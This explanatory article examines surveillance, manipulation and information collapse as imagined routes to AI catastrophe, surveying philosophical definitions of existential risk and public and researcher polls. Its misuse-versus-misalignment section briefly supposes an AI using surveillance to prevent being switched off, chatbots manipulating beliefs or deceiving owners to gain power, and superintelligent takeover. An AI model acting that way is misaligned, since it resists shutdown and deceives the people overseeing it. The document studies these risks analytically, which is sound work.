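# Surveillance, manipulation and information collapse as imagined routes to AI catastrophe

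## What are the surveillance, manipulation and information-collapse scenarios?

Surveillance, manipulation and information collapse are three ways in which people imagine artificial intelligence (AI) ruining a society through information rather than through robots, bombs or plagues. Researchers discuss much the same dangers under the names power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control that others can no longer check, and epistemic risk, the risk that a society loses its ability to form accurate beliefs and correct its mistakes.

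In the surveillance scenario, a government or a large company uses AI to watch everyone all the time. Earlier police states could not hire enough people to read every letter. AI reads every message, recognises every face on every street camera, and flags two people who complained about the president last week and have now started meeting for coffee. The authorities intervene before the two have planned anything. After a few years, people stop trying to organise and lose the power to oppose whoever is watching them.

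In the manipulation scenario, people get their news, advice and some of their company from AI on their phones, and a ruling party or a handful of firms own that AI. The owners use it to work out what frightens each user and what each user likes to hear. Over months it nudges millions of people towards a candidate or a war without force, and they all think the idea was their own. They lose their independent judgement and may never notice. In some versions, the AI does this for its own ends and deceives its owners too.

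In the information-collapse scenario, thousands of people do the damage without anyone directing it. Swindlers clone a daughter's voice to ask for money, campaigns fake their rivals' speeches, and teenagers make fakes out of boredom. Deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that show something that did not happen) become so common that people stop believing real recordings too. A mayor caught on tape taking a bribe can then call the tape a fake. Researchers call this advantage for the guilty the liar's dividend. Eventually people no longer know which sources to trust, and neighbours cannot agree even on basic local facts, such as whether there was a flood.

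These stories combine fears that ordinary people express. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans about AI. Some wrote of unauthorised surveillance and of exploitation by corporations and governments. One feared "videos of public figures saying things they never did", and another feared "AI impersonating the voices of loved ones".

### Who is in control

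The surveillance and manipulation scenarios require someone to control information, whether a dictator, a company or the AI itself, while information collapse can happen without anyone in control. A mayor who has taken a bribe, for example, can benefit from the confusion without having directed it. The scenarios also damage knowledge in different ways. A surveillance state may have excellent information but keep it to itself. A manipulated population may agree on everything, including things that are false. After information collapses, people no longer agree on what is true, and manipulation becomes harder too, because an audience that trusts nothing has no reason to trust the manipulator.

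A condition could last even if nobody chose it. The philosopher Toby Ord classifies dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, and one type is the undesired dystopia, which nobody wants. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this type with a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the rules, but they last because nobody can safely be the first to stop obeying them. Information collapse could persist for a similar reason. Each campaign gains a little from one more fake, whatever its rivals do, but together the fakes leave every campaign unable to prove anything. The thought experiment shows only that such a trap is possible,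 and it would take evidence to establish whether real societies fall into it.

Ord's other two types of dystopia fit surveillance and manipulation fairly well. Surveillance would sustain an enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest. Manipulation, if it worked completely, would produce a desired dystopia, whose inhabitants like it because someone has taught them to.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

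Experts have not agreed on how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set a threshold so that experts could estimate how likely various AI risks were to cross it. The threshold was more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Lock-in means a state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, that can no longer be reversed. These criteria are not equally severe. One severe hurricane can do 100 billion dollars of damage, and Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Still, the criteria give a rough sense of what counts as a catastrophe, and they include political harms that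 kill nobody.

Extinction is harder to define than it looks. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out one day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. People fear extinction that comes early. It also would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another intelligent, sentient species. Greaves therefore tries a narrower definition, the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, but finds that it leaves out outcomes that worry risk analysts just as much, such as an oppressive regime using advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.

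An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part of that definition, about curtailed potential, is the relevant one for a society that is watched, lied to or confused.

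Bostrom sorts risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. For a whole country, a recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable. A terminal outcome does not have to be deadly. Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a person and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people, because the victims survive but can never again live the sort of life they aspire to. A permanent world dictatorship would be terminal for humanity for the same reason. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could eventually recover.

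Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the same idea in terms of lock-in: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures." Those futures may contain no humans, no civilisation, or an intact civilisation with little or no value. Ord is also more careful than most about the word "permanent". In a passage that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reproduces in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord writes that a dystopia need not be impossible to escape, or last for millions of years, to count as existential. But it must be a turning point, so that when it ends, humanity is much more likely to go on to collapse or extinction than to recover. Ord calls a dystopia that leaves humanity's chances open "a dark age in our story".

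If extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents good future lives, then anything else that prevents them belongs in the same category, even if everyone alive today survives. Some philosophers doubt that early extinction would be so bad, since people who never exist can't miss anything. Greaves observes that even these philosophers would probably count a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of this kind, so the political scenarios have rather broader support than extinction does.

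A harder objection concerns what "potential" means. Bostrom listed a world government protected against revolt by advanced surveillance or mind control, but his stated reason was that it might stop humanity from ever reaching a "posthuman" level. Someone who fears being watched would object instead that life under such a government is wretched. A free, comfortable world that never advanced any further would be a disaster by Bostrom's definition, though hardly anyone outside philosophy would call it one. A permanent police state would be a disaster for both reasons.

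Greaves also uses this kind of case to raise a practical problem. Suppose AI helps a totalitarian movement take over the world, and its rule looks certain to last. People living a year later could only estimate the chance that it would. The same is true of anyone judging these scenarios in advance.

### Three tests

Bostrom's "intensity" packs together how much people lose and whether they can get it back. For surveillance, manipulation and information collapse it is better to ask separately, which gives three tests:

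- **Reach:** how many people does it affect?
- **Loss:** how much does each of them lose?
- **Permanence:** is society unable to recover?

A harm is a catastrophe if its reach and the loss it causes are both great, and it is existential only if it is also permanent. The ten-year Reich is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because it ends. These tests don't measure how likely a harm is.

In one hypothetical scenario, a faked video swings an election. Two days before a close presidential vote, a deepfake spreads that shows one candidate taking a bribe, and enough voters believe it to give the other candidate a narrow win. Among the eight worries put to Americans in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), the leading one was the use of realistic AI fakes to manipulate an election.

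The reach is large: everyone in the country, and many people abroad if the country is a powerful one. The loss is uneven. Most citizens get a government they did not quite choose, which may change their lives very little, while a minority could lose their health care, their right to stay or, if the new president starts a war, their lives. On permanence the example fails. Reporters expose the fake, courts and legislators still limit what the winner can do, and in four or five years the voters can throw the winner out. (It is not even clear that this sort of thing has happened yet. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, judged early that year that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election outcomes, though better AI could change that.)

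One bad election would become part of a larger scenario only if something further happened. The winner might use AI surveillance to find and silence opponents so that they never faced another vote. The winner's party might use the same kind of fake at every election, so that voting no longer corrected anything. Or exposing the fake might do more damage than the fake itself, if voters concluded that no recording or count could be trusted and refused to accept any later result. Each of these is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, makes such claims explicit. Bales compares threat modeling to NASA's planning of a space mission, in which engineers don't have to prove that a part will fail, only that the failure is plausible enough to look into.

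The further step may be a series of harms rather than a single event. Ord treats an existential catastrophe as one decisive moment at which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms such as misinformation and lost privacy weaken a society's resilience for years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it cannot recover from. On that view, the faked video matters as one of many small harms. The permanence test becomes harder to apply because no single harm would pass it, but the sequence as a whole still has to.

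### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm from people using AI badly, while misalignment is harm from AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. Either can lead to much the same disaster, and Bostrom described such a pair of scenarios in 2002. In one, somebody programs a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with faulty goals, and it takes over and carries them out. In the other, a small group controls the first superintelligence, picks its goals and forms a world government based on the group's own narrow values.

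All three scenarios have a misuse version and a misalignment version. In the familiar misuse version of the surveillance scenario, a ruler uses an obedient AI to watch people. In the misalignment version, an AI with access to the cameras and records uses them to stop people from switching it off. Some cases of misuse look like misalignment. A newer edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes an AI that keeps enforcing a dictator's aims long after the dictator has died. This is misuse because the AI is doing exactly what the dictator intended, even if no living person wants it to.

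Manipulation counts as misuse when a political party or a company tunes a chatbot to win people over to its side. It would be misalignment if a chatbot's makers wanted only to keep users coming back, and the chatbot turned out to do so by changing their beliefs, or if an AI talked people into giving it power. In the misuse version of information collapse, swindlers and campaigns cause the damage. In the misaligned version, an AI built to inform people has instead learned to produce whatever holds their attention, true or false.

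The two labels leave out a good deal of information collapse, though. When an AI simply gets a fact wrong, it is pursuing no aim of its own and nobody is misusing it. Bales, who borrows a scheme from the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, adds accidents and systemic harms, which emerge from the actions of many agents and have no single culprit or moment. Much of the information-collapse story is systemic. One AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The expert's first example was fake news undermining a common view of the world.

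## How many people fear them, and how do they describe them?

Just over half of Americans say they worry about AI and misinformation when a poll lists it, but fewer than one in five mention it when asked to name their own fears. The figures for surveillance are usually slightly lower than those for misinformation in both kinds of survey. Concern about manipulation is harder to measure, because pollsters divide it among scams, propaganda and the loss of independent thought. Most of the figures come from the United States, and they rarely show whether people had a catastrophe in mind or something milder.

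### Choosing from a list

The largest survey comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over for the company between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible AI harms concerned them personally, then rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose any of the top four points, from "somewhat worried" up. 64% worried about job loss, 56% about "cognitive dependency" (leaning on AI until people can no longer think for themselves) and 52% about misinformation. Surveillance and criminal use of AI were also among the five most common fears, but only three of the 20 harms worried a majority, so the share for surveillance must have been below half.

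YouGov found much higher numbers in its own poll of 2,177 adult US citizens, conducted from 18 February to 1 March 2026. In that poll, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation, 83% about its effects on personal privacy and 76% about its effects on government surveillance. But the questions were about technology in general, so someone who dislikes Facebook rumours or phone tracking could say they were concerned without thinking about AI. Many people do fear older forms of surveillance. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 50.7% were afraid or very afraid of corporations tracking their personal data, slightly more than feared AI replacing people at work. The YouGov figures are most useful when compared with each other. In the same poll, 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. About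 twice as many were concerned about misinformation, and nearly twice as many about government surveillance.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a much smaller study and gives the wording of every item. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 people in the United States and asked them to rate 16 concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, defined as false or misleading content, such as deepfakes and swarms of bots posing as humans, that undermines public trust and democracy. Scams and the manipulation of individuals, for example by faking the voice of someone they know, ranked second. Authoritarian control ranked third, defined as regimes or other powerful bodies using AI for "pervasive surveillance, manipulation, and suppression of freedoms on a massive scale". Job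 loss ranked fourth, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth, below students passing off AI essays as their own.

The top three items roughly match information collapse, manipulation and surveillance. The manipulation item is mostly about fraud against individuals, while manipulation of a whole population is part of the item on authoritarian control. The rankings therefore don't show how much people fear the manipulation scenario by itself.

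"Concentration of power" came fifth. The researchers defined it as a small number of individuals, corporations or governments gaining disproportionate control over society by monopolising advanced AI. Its average was slightly lower than that of authoritarian control, which came third, and the difference is probably real because the margins of error do not overlap. The gap is a little odd, since a regime that uses AI to watch and punish everyone must already have a great deal of power, so anyone who fears authoritarian control has reason to fear concentrated power too. The most likely explanation is that people react to what somebody might do to them. Being watched and silenced is easy to picture, but the harm from a monopoly on advanced AI depends on what its owners do next. Wording may also explain some of the gap, since the short definition of authoritarian control lists harms and the definition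 of concentrated power does not. Longer explanations might not change much. Half the participants also read a full description of each concern, with examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

Someone who is very worried about deepfakes is likely to be worried about surveillance and jobs too. A single factor, roughly a person's general level of worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in answers across all 16 concerns. More people reported high concern about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). We would expect this gap if people feared damaged elections and police states, which affect everyone at once.

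Politics made little difference to overall concern in the Clearer Thinking study, and Anthropic also found broad agreement between the parties in late 2025. This may be changing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The question covered AI risks as a whole, so the gap may differ for surveillance and misinformation.

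Pollsters get strong reactions when they describe a specific event. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, researchers asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how "concerned or worried" they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, on a seven-point scale. Respondents were most concerned about realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information to influence an election. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about this and another 18% "very concerned", while fewer than 10% were unconcerned or only a little concerned. AI-generated calls or messages that trick people into giving away their social security or credit card numbers came second, with just over half very or extremely concerned.

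Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that AI "harming the political process" had risen to third among all American fears in Chapman University's newest survey, from spring 2026. Only corrupt government officials and another world war frightened more people. No fear about AI had reached the top ten in earlier years.

### In people's own words

Fewer people raise these subjects unprompted. For *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 to rate the risks of AI for society and then explain the main reason for their rating. Of those surveyed, 57% rated the risks as high or very high. Among them, 27% said that AI would erode human abilities and connections, 18% named its effect on accurate information, 17% doubted that people could control it, and 11% pointed to crime and other nefarious uses. The 18% who named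 accurate information make up about 10% of all adults. Surveillance was not among the four leading reasons.

One man in his thirties wrote that AI "can create misinformation a lot faster than people can". A man in his forties feared that, with faked voices and likenesses, "innocent people could be framed for doing or saying things they didn't do". Pew gave the second answer as an example of nefarious use, so the 18% probably leaves out some people who worried about deepfakes.

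Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on a far larger set of open-ended answers. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. To learn about their fears, the interviewer asked whether anyone could develop AI in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could count in several. People raised 2.3 concerns on average. Unreliability was the most common, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Misinformation came up in 13.6% of interviews, surveillance and privacy in 13.1%, and existential risk in 6.7%.

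The headings are broad, which limits what the percentages can prove. Misinformation covered deepfakes, propaganda and the "erosion of shared reality", but apparently some ordinary mistakes too. An American quoted under that heading complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" on users, because the assistant sounds sure and is often wrong. The surveillance heading included a fear much milder than a police state, though perhaps closer to how most people would first experience one. A Dutch office worker imagined AI built mostly for advertising and spying, until "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me".

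Manipulation had no category of its own. A student in Japan came close to describing it, telling the interviewer that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". Anthropic put the remark under autonomy and agency (21.9%), together with worries about forced AI adoption and decisions without human oversight. It put propaganda under misinformation, scams under malicious use, and chatbots that encourage users' delusions under sycophancy. Adding these categories up would not give a total for manipulation, because each includes many other concerns and many people appear in more than one.

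The 6.7% for existential risk is better read as the share who brought up AI that becomes uncontrollable or superintelligent, is misaligned with humanity, or threatens extinction. Anthropic listed "authoritarian control" under surveillance and "erosion of shared reality" under misinformation. Somebody who feared a permanent dictatorship run with AI would fear an existential catastrophe in the philosophers' sense, but could easily have counted only towards the 13.1% for surveillance, along with people who dislike targeted advertising, and the interviews do not separate these two groups.

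The people interviewed were also unusual. They all used Claude, most had found it useful enough to keep using, and they had just spent part of the interview describing what they hoped AI would do for them. Being interviewed by an AI may have made some of them less frank and others more so.

Concern about surveillance stood out most in Western Europe, where it came up in 17% of interviews, and was lowest in East Asia, at 7%. East Asian users talked more about losing their mental abilities (18%) and loss of meaning (13%).

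The study by Moreira and colleagues is a useful check because its 330 participants were chosen to resemble the American population and did not have to be users of any product. They described their fears in their own words and rated them from 0 ("No fear") to 10 ("Terrified"). The researchers then sorted the fears into themes and counted how often each came up. Job losses came up most often, with 144 mentions. Irresponsible use of AI had 66, but this was a mixed theme that included unauthorised surveillance, crime, exploitation by companies and governments, and AI's energy use. Misinformation had 55, so at most one participant in six raised it, and most of those who did mentioned deepfakes.

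### Why the same fear scores 52% and 14%

The surveys can look contradictory until one compares what a respondent had to do to be counted.

| Survey | What counted | Misinformation | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2026 | At least "somewhat concerned" about technology's effect | 84% | 76% |
| Anthropic's list, late 2025 | At least "somewhat worried", from 20 harms | 52% | Under 50% |
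| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Main reason for rating AI's risks high | 18% of that group, about 10% of adults | Not a leading reason |
| Moreira and colleagues, 2025 | Any mention in a short written answer | At most 17% | Part of a theme with at most 20% |
| Anthropic's interviews, late 2025 | Any mention in a conversation | 13.6% | 13.1% |

The same opinions about AI can produce different survey results depending on how researchers ask about them. For example, a nurse might think AI will make her colleagues lazy and also be uneasy about deepfakes. If shown a list of concerns, she would tick both. If Pew asked for her main reason for concern, she would write about her colleagues, and the results would not include her unease about deepfakes. In a longer interview she might mention deepfakes, or she might talk instead about a chatbot that gave her the wrong dose for a drug.

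People shown a list are reminded of fears that they hold but were not thinking about. They can also agree to several worries at once, and mild unease counts as much as dread. The 52% therefore measures how widely people accept misinformation as something to worry about. Free answers measure which fears come to mind first, so the 80 or 90% who don't mention a fear may still worry about it. The list is more useful for predicting whether voters would back a law on deepfakes, and free answers are more useful for learning what troubles people most.

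Anthropic's two studies make the best comparison, since the same company ran them within weeks of each other. Job loss was a concern for 64% of people in the survey, which listed possible harms, but only 22% in the interviews. That is roughly a threefold difference, and the difference for misinformation was almost fourfold. Misinformation may therefore depend more on prompting than job loss does, as a fear that people readily agree with but seldom bring up. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups differed. The interviews were with Claude users worldwide, while the survey covered Americans. The heaviest AI users in the survey were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms, so some of the difference between the studies is probably due to who was answering.

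Neither format shows much about how severe a harm people expect. A person who answers "somewhat worried" might expect a few fake videos or the end of democracy. The seven-point scale in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* separates mild from extreme worry, but a person can be extremely concerned about a harm that is neither permanent nor very large.

Polls can also measure what people have already noticed. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026. *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that many Americans struggle to work out which information is true, and that fewer than half trust information from government agencies. Nearly two-thirds of adults had tuned out news about government and politics because of fatigue or overload. This looks like a mild form of information collapse, in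 which people stop sorting true from false and turn away. But AI is only one possible cause, and politicians may be a bigger one. About half of adults thought that each party's campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports similar pessimism in a national poll that Elon University conducted from 14 to 18 May 2026. In that poll, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information as AI advances, while 15% were confident. Among users of chatbots and similar AI, 22% said they had felt manipulated, which could mean anything from noticing flattery to suspecting a political agenda. This figure excludes people who were manipulated without knowing it, who are the main concern in the manipulation scenario.

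### Older than chatbots

People worried about AI surveillance and AI fakes more than four years before ChatGPT came out. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, carried out between 6 and 14 June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford (now GovAI). The survey listed 13 problems that AI might cause. Each respondent saw five of them at random, estimated the chance that each would affect large numbers of people within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it.

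The four problems that scored highest on likelihood and importance together were AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and threats to data privacy. Respondents rated a critical AI system failure that kills a tenth of humanity as less likely and slightly less important. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people were marking down the importance of events they thought improbable, since a disaster on that scale would matter more than a privacy violation if it happened. They also noted that the news media had covered the top four problems widely at the time.

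Chatbots did not create these fears, although they may have changed what people picture. In 2018, "fake content" mostly meant something people read or watched online. By 2025, some of Moreira and colleagues' respondents were thinking of a phone call imitating a relative's voice.

The 2018 figures can't show whether worry has grown, because respondents then judged how important it was to manage each problem, while later pollsters asked whether people were worried. Someone can think a problem is important without worrying about it.

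### People, machines and the companies in between

When asked to choose, more Americans say they fear people misusing AI than AI acting alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (released 30 September 2026) reports that 52% of adults nationwide were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Human misuse led even though the poll came out after a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents. In Anthropic's list of 20 harms, surveillance, criminal use and terrorism also each worried more people than AI "going rogue".

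But a forced choice can exaggerate a division. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so many who picked human misuse must also fear AI itself. The question also had no option for information collapse that nobody directs. A person worried about millions of small fakes and careless errors would presumably have chosen "humans", even with no particular culprit in mind.

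Americans have little trust in the companies that build AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had no obvious reason to understate that trust. In YouGov's poll of early 2026, only 22% of Americans trusted politicians at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, the lowest of 14 groups.

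This distrust fits the surveillance and manipulation scenarios, in which a government or a large company is usually in control. But it does not prove that people distrust AI companies *because* they expect to be spied on or manipulated. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot, or who thinks the firms are reckless about safety, would give the same answer.

Companies seem to have had a better reputation in 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe found that 44% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI, and 41% had that much confidence in them to manage it in the public interest. The fall from 41% to 15% is an imprecise measure of the change, because "tech companies" in 2018 brought to mind firms that sold phones and books, and the wording of the question has also changed. The ranking of institutions is safer evidence, since respondents in each survey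 answered the same question about all of them. In 2018 technology companies were well ahead of the federal government, which was at 26%. By late 2025 AI companies had fallen behind it, even though trust in the government was also low.

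## Do the public and AI researchers count these outcomes as catastrophes?

Surveys do not yet show whether the public or AI researchers think surveillance, manipulation or information collapse could ruin a society. Both groups put false information at or near the top of their lists of AI harms. But pollsters mostly ask how worried people are or how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, and neither question measures whether people would consider a permanent police state a catastrophe.

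How much people worry about a harm is a poor guide to how bad they expect it to be. Many people worry about having their bank card stolen, but hardly any think card theft will make the country collapse. Someone who believes that a permanent dictatorship run with AI would be about the worst thing that could happen to humanity might still tell a pollster that they are only "somewhat worried", because they put the chance of it at 1%.

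### The missing survey

The obvious way to answer this question is to ask people to explain in their own words how AI would cause a catastrophe, then count how many describe surveillance, manipulation or a loss of shared truth. We found no survey that does this, though one may exist.

In a 2023 survey of Americans for *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but the statement didn't specify how. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to make humanity extinct within 100 years. They estimated that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. They put every mention of AI or robots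 in one category, so the results don't separate people who imagined killer robots from people who imagined AI propaganda starting a war. People also pick AI more often when they see it on a list, as 17% did in a YouGov poll the year before. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI unless prompted, or may not mention it for fear of looking silly.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closest to the missing survey. The researchers were concerned with dangers ranging from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation, and they asked registered US voters and AI experts how likely 18 specific risks were and how great their impact would be. Asking both questions distinguishes dreadful but unlikely outcomes from likely but minor ones. Overall, voters considered the risks more likely and more severe than the experts did. However,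 the researchers chose the risks, so the results cannot show which ones voters would have thought of unprompted.

Broad answer categories can also hide what respondents mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed chatbots rather than people, but its list of causes illustrates the problem. The chatbots had to choose the most likely primary cause of an AI catastrophe from malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. "Malicious use" covered engineered pathogens and the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as well as "propaganda, censorship, and surveillance". If a person chose it, nobody could tell which of these they had in mind.

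A better survey would begin with a question that doesn't name a mechanism or require anyone to die. It might ask people to suppose that, fifty years from now, AI has done terrible and lasting damage to human society, and to describe what most likely happened. They would answer before seeing any list of possibilities. Follow-up questions would cover the three tests of reach, loss and permanence. Another would ask how likely respondents think their scenario is, since people can describe a disaster they don't expect.

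The researchers would then code the mechanism, the person or thing in control, and the outcome separately. Suppose a bus driver writes that the government will know everything about everyone and nobody will dare to protest. Coders would record surveillance as the mechanism and a government as the one in control. If she adds that voters would stop it after a few years, they would record the outcome as a harm that society recovers from, not an existential catastrophe. If she says it would never end, they would record an existential catastrophe. They could record several mechanisms for one answer, because people often combine the scenarios. Two coders would work independently so that readers could see how often they agreed.

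### People who say AI won't cause extinction

Some people who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI still worry about AI for political reasons. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample, asked people for their reasons, and categorised the answers of the 31.2% who disagreed.

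Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems, often climate change, mattered more, 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet, and 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction. This last group makes up about 7% of the whole sample, and some of its members accepted that AI was dangerous in other ways. One called the extinction risk overblown and saw much more danger in "governments around the world using the tech on their own people". Another thought that AI could do harm as a tool, but not physical harm.

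Nobody asked the person who feared governments whether they expected the oppression to last. Rethink Priorities did not publish how many people in the "not extinction" group had other fears, so these comments show only that some did. The researchers also did not code the comments of people who *agreed* with the statement. Some of them may have read "extinction" loosely and had a ruined society in mind.

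The statement's wording probably put off some respondents who took AI seriously. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, but someone can think AI is less urgent than nuclear war and still think it could end democracy.

### Headlines and campaign messages

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing, such as deepfakes and biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

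The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics written the same way. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its present harms, and another about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then judged what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be.

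Reading headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms therefore looks weak, at least for five headlines read in a single sitting. Years of such coverage could have a different effect.

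The severity ratings are more relevant here, but they are hard to interpret. Participants in the third experiment thought present harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They also gave AI's benefits about the same impact score. The question asked how "significant" each outcome would be, and people can reasonably call almost any large change significant. The ratings probably measured importance in a vague sense, so they cannot show that anyone thought misinformation catastrophic, or as grave as the end of humanity.

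Hoes and Gilardi also classified misinformation in advance as an immediate risk rather than an existential one, so respondents who believed that fakes would eventually destroy a society's ability to govern itself could not say so.

Campaigners have studied which fears move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

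None of the six themes was surveillance, manipulation or misinformation, although these are among the leading fears about AI in other polls. The closest message, in the mental health theme, came from an imagined user whose AI therapist had made them "doubt what's even real anymore". That message did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. But it concerned one person's sense of reality, and a message about faked evidence in court might do much better.

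Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, wanted to know how to win support for regulating AI. They argue that extinction is too abstract for most people and too unpleasant to think about. If they are right, a call in a daughter's cloned voice should move people more than a slow loss of trust in everything, even if the loss of trust would be far worse. So people may not sign a petition about an outcome they would consider a catastrophe.

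### What worries AI researchers

AI researchers name misinformation as their main worry more often than existential risk, but few name either. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed answers from 4,260 people who had recently published research on AI or its uses. In June and July 2024, they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They coded the 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three per answer.

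Malicious use was the researchers' most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Power concentration had 3.9%, existential risk 3.4% and manipulation 1.9%. There was no category for surveillance, so researchers who feared it could have been counted under privacy (4.0%), power concentration or malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific use. A respondent who wrote only that governments would abuse AI might have meant a police state or an army of drones.

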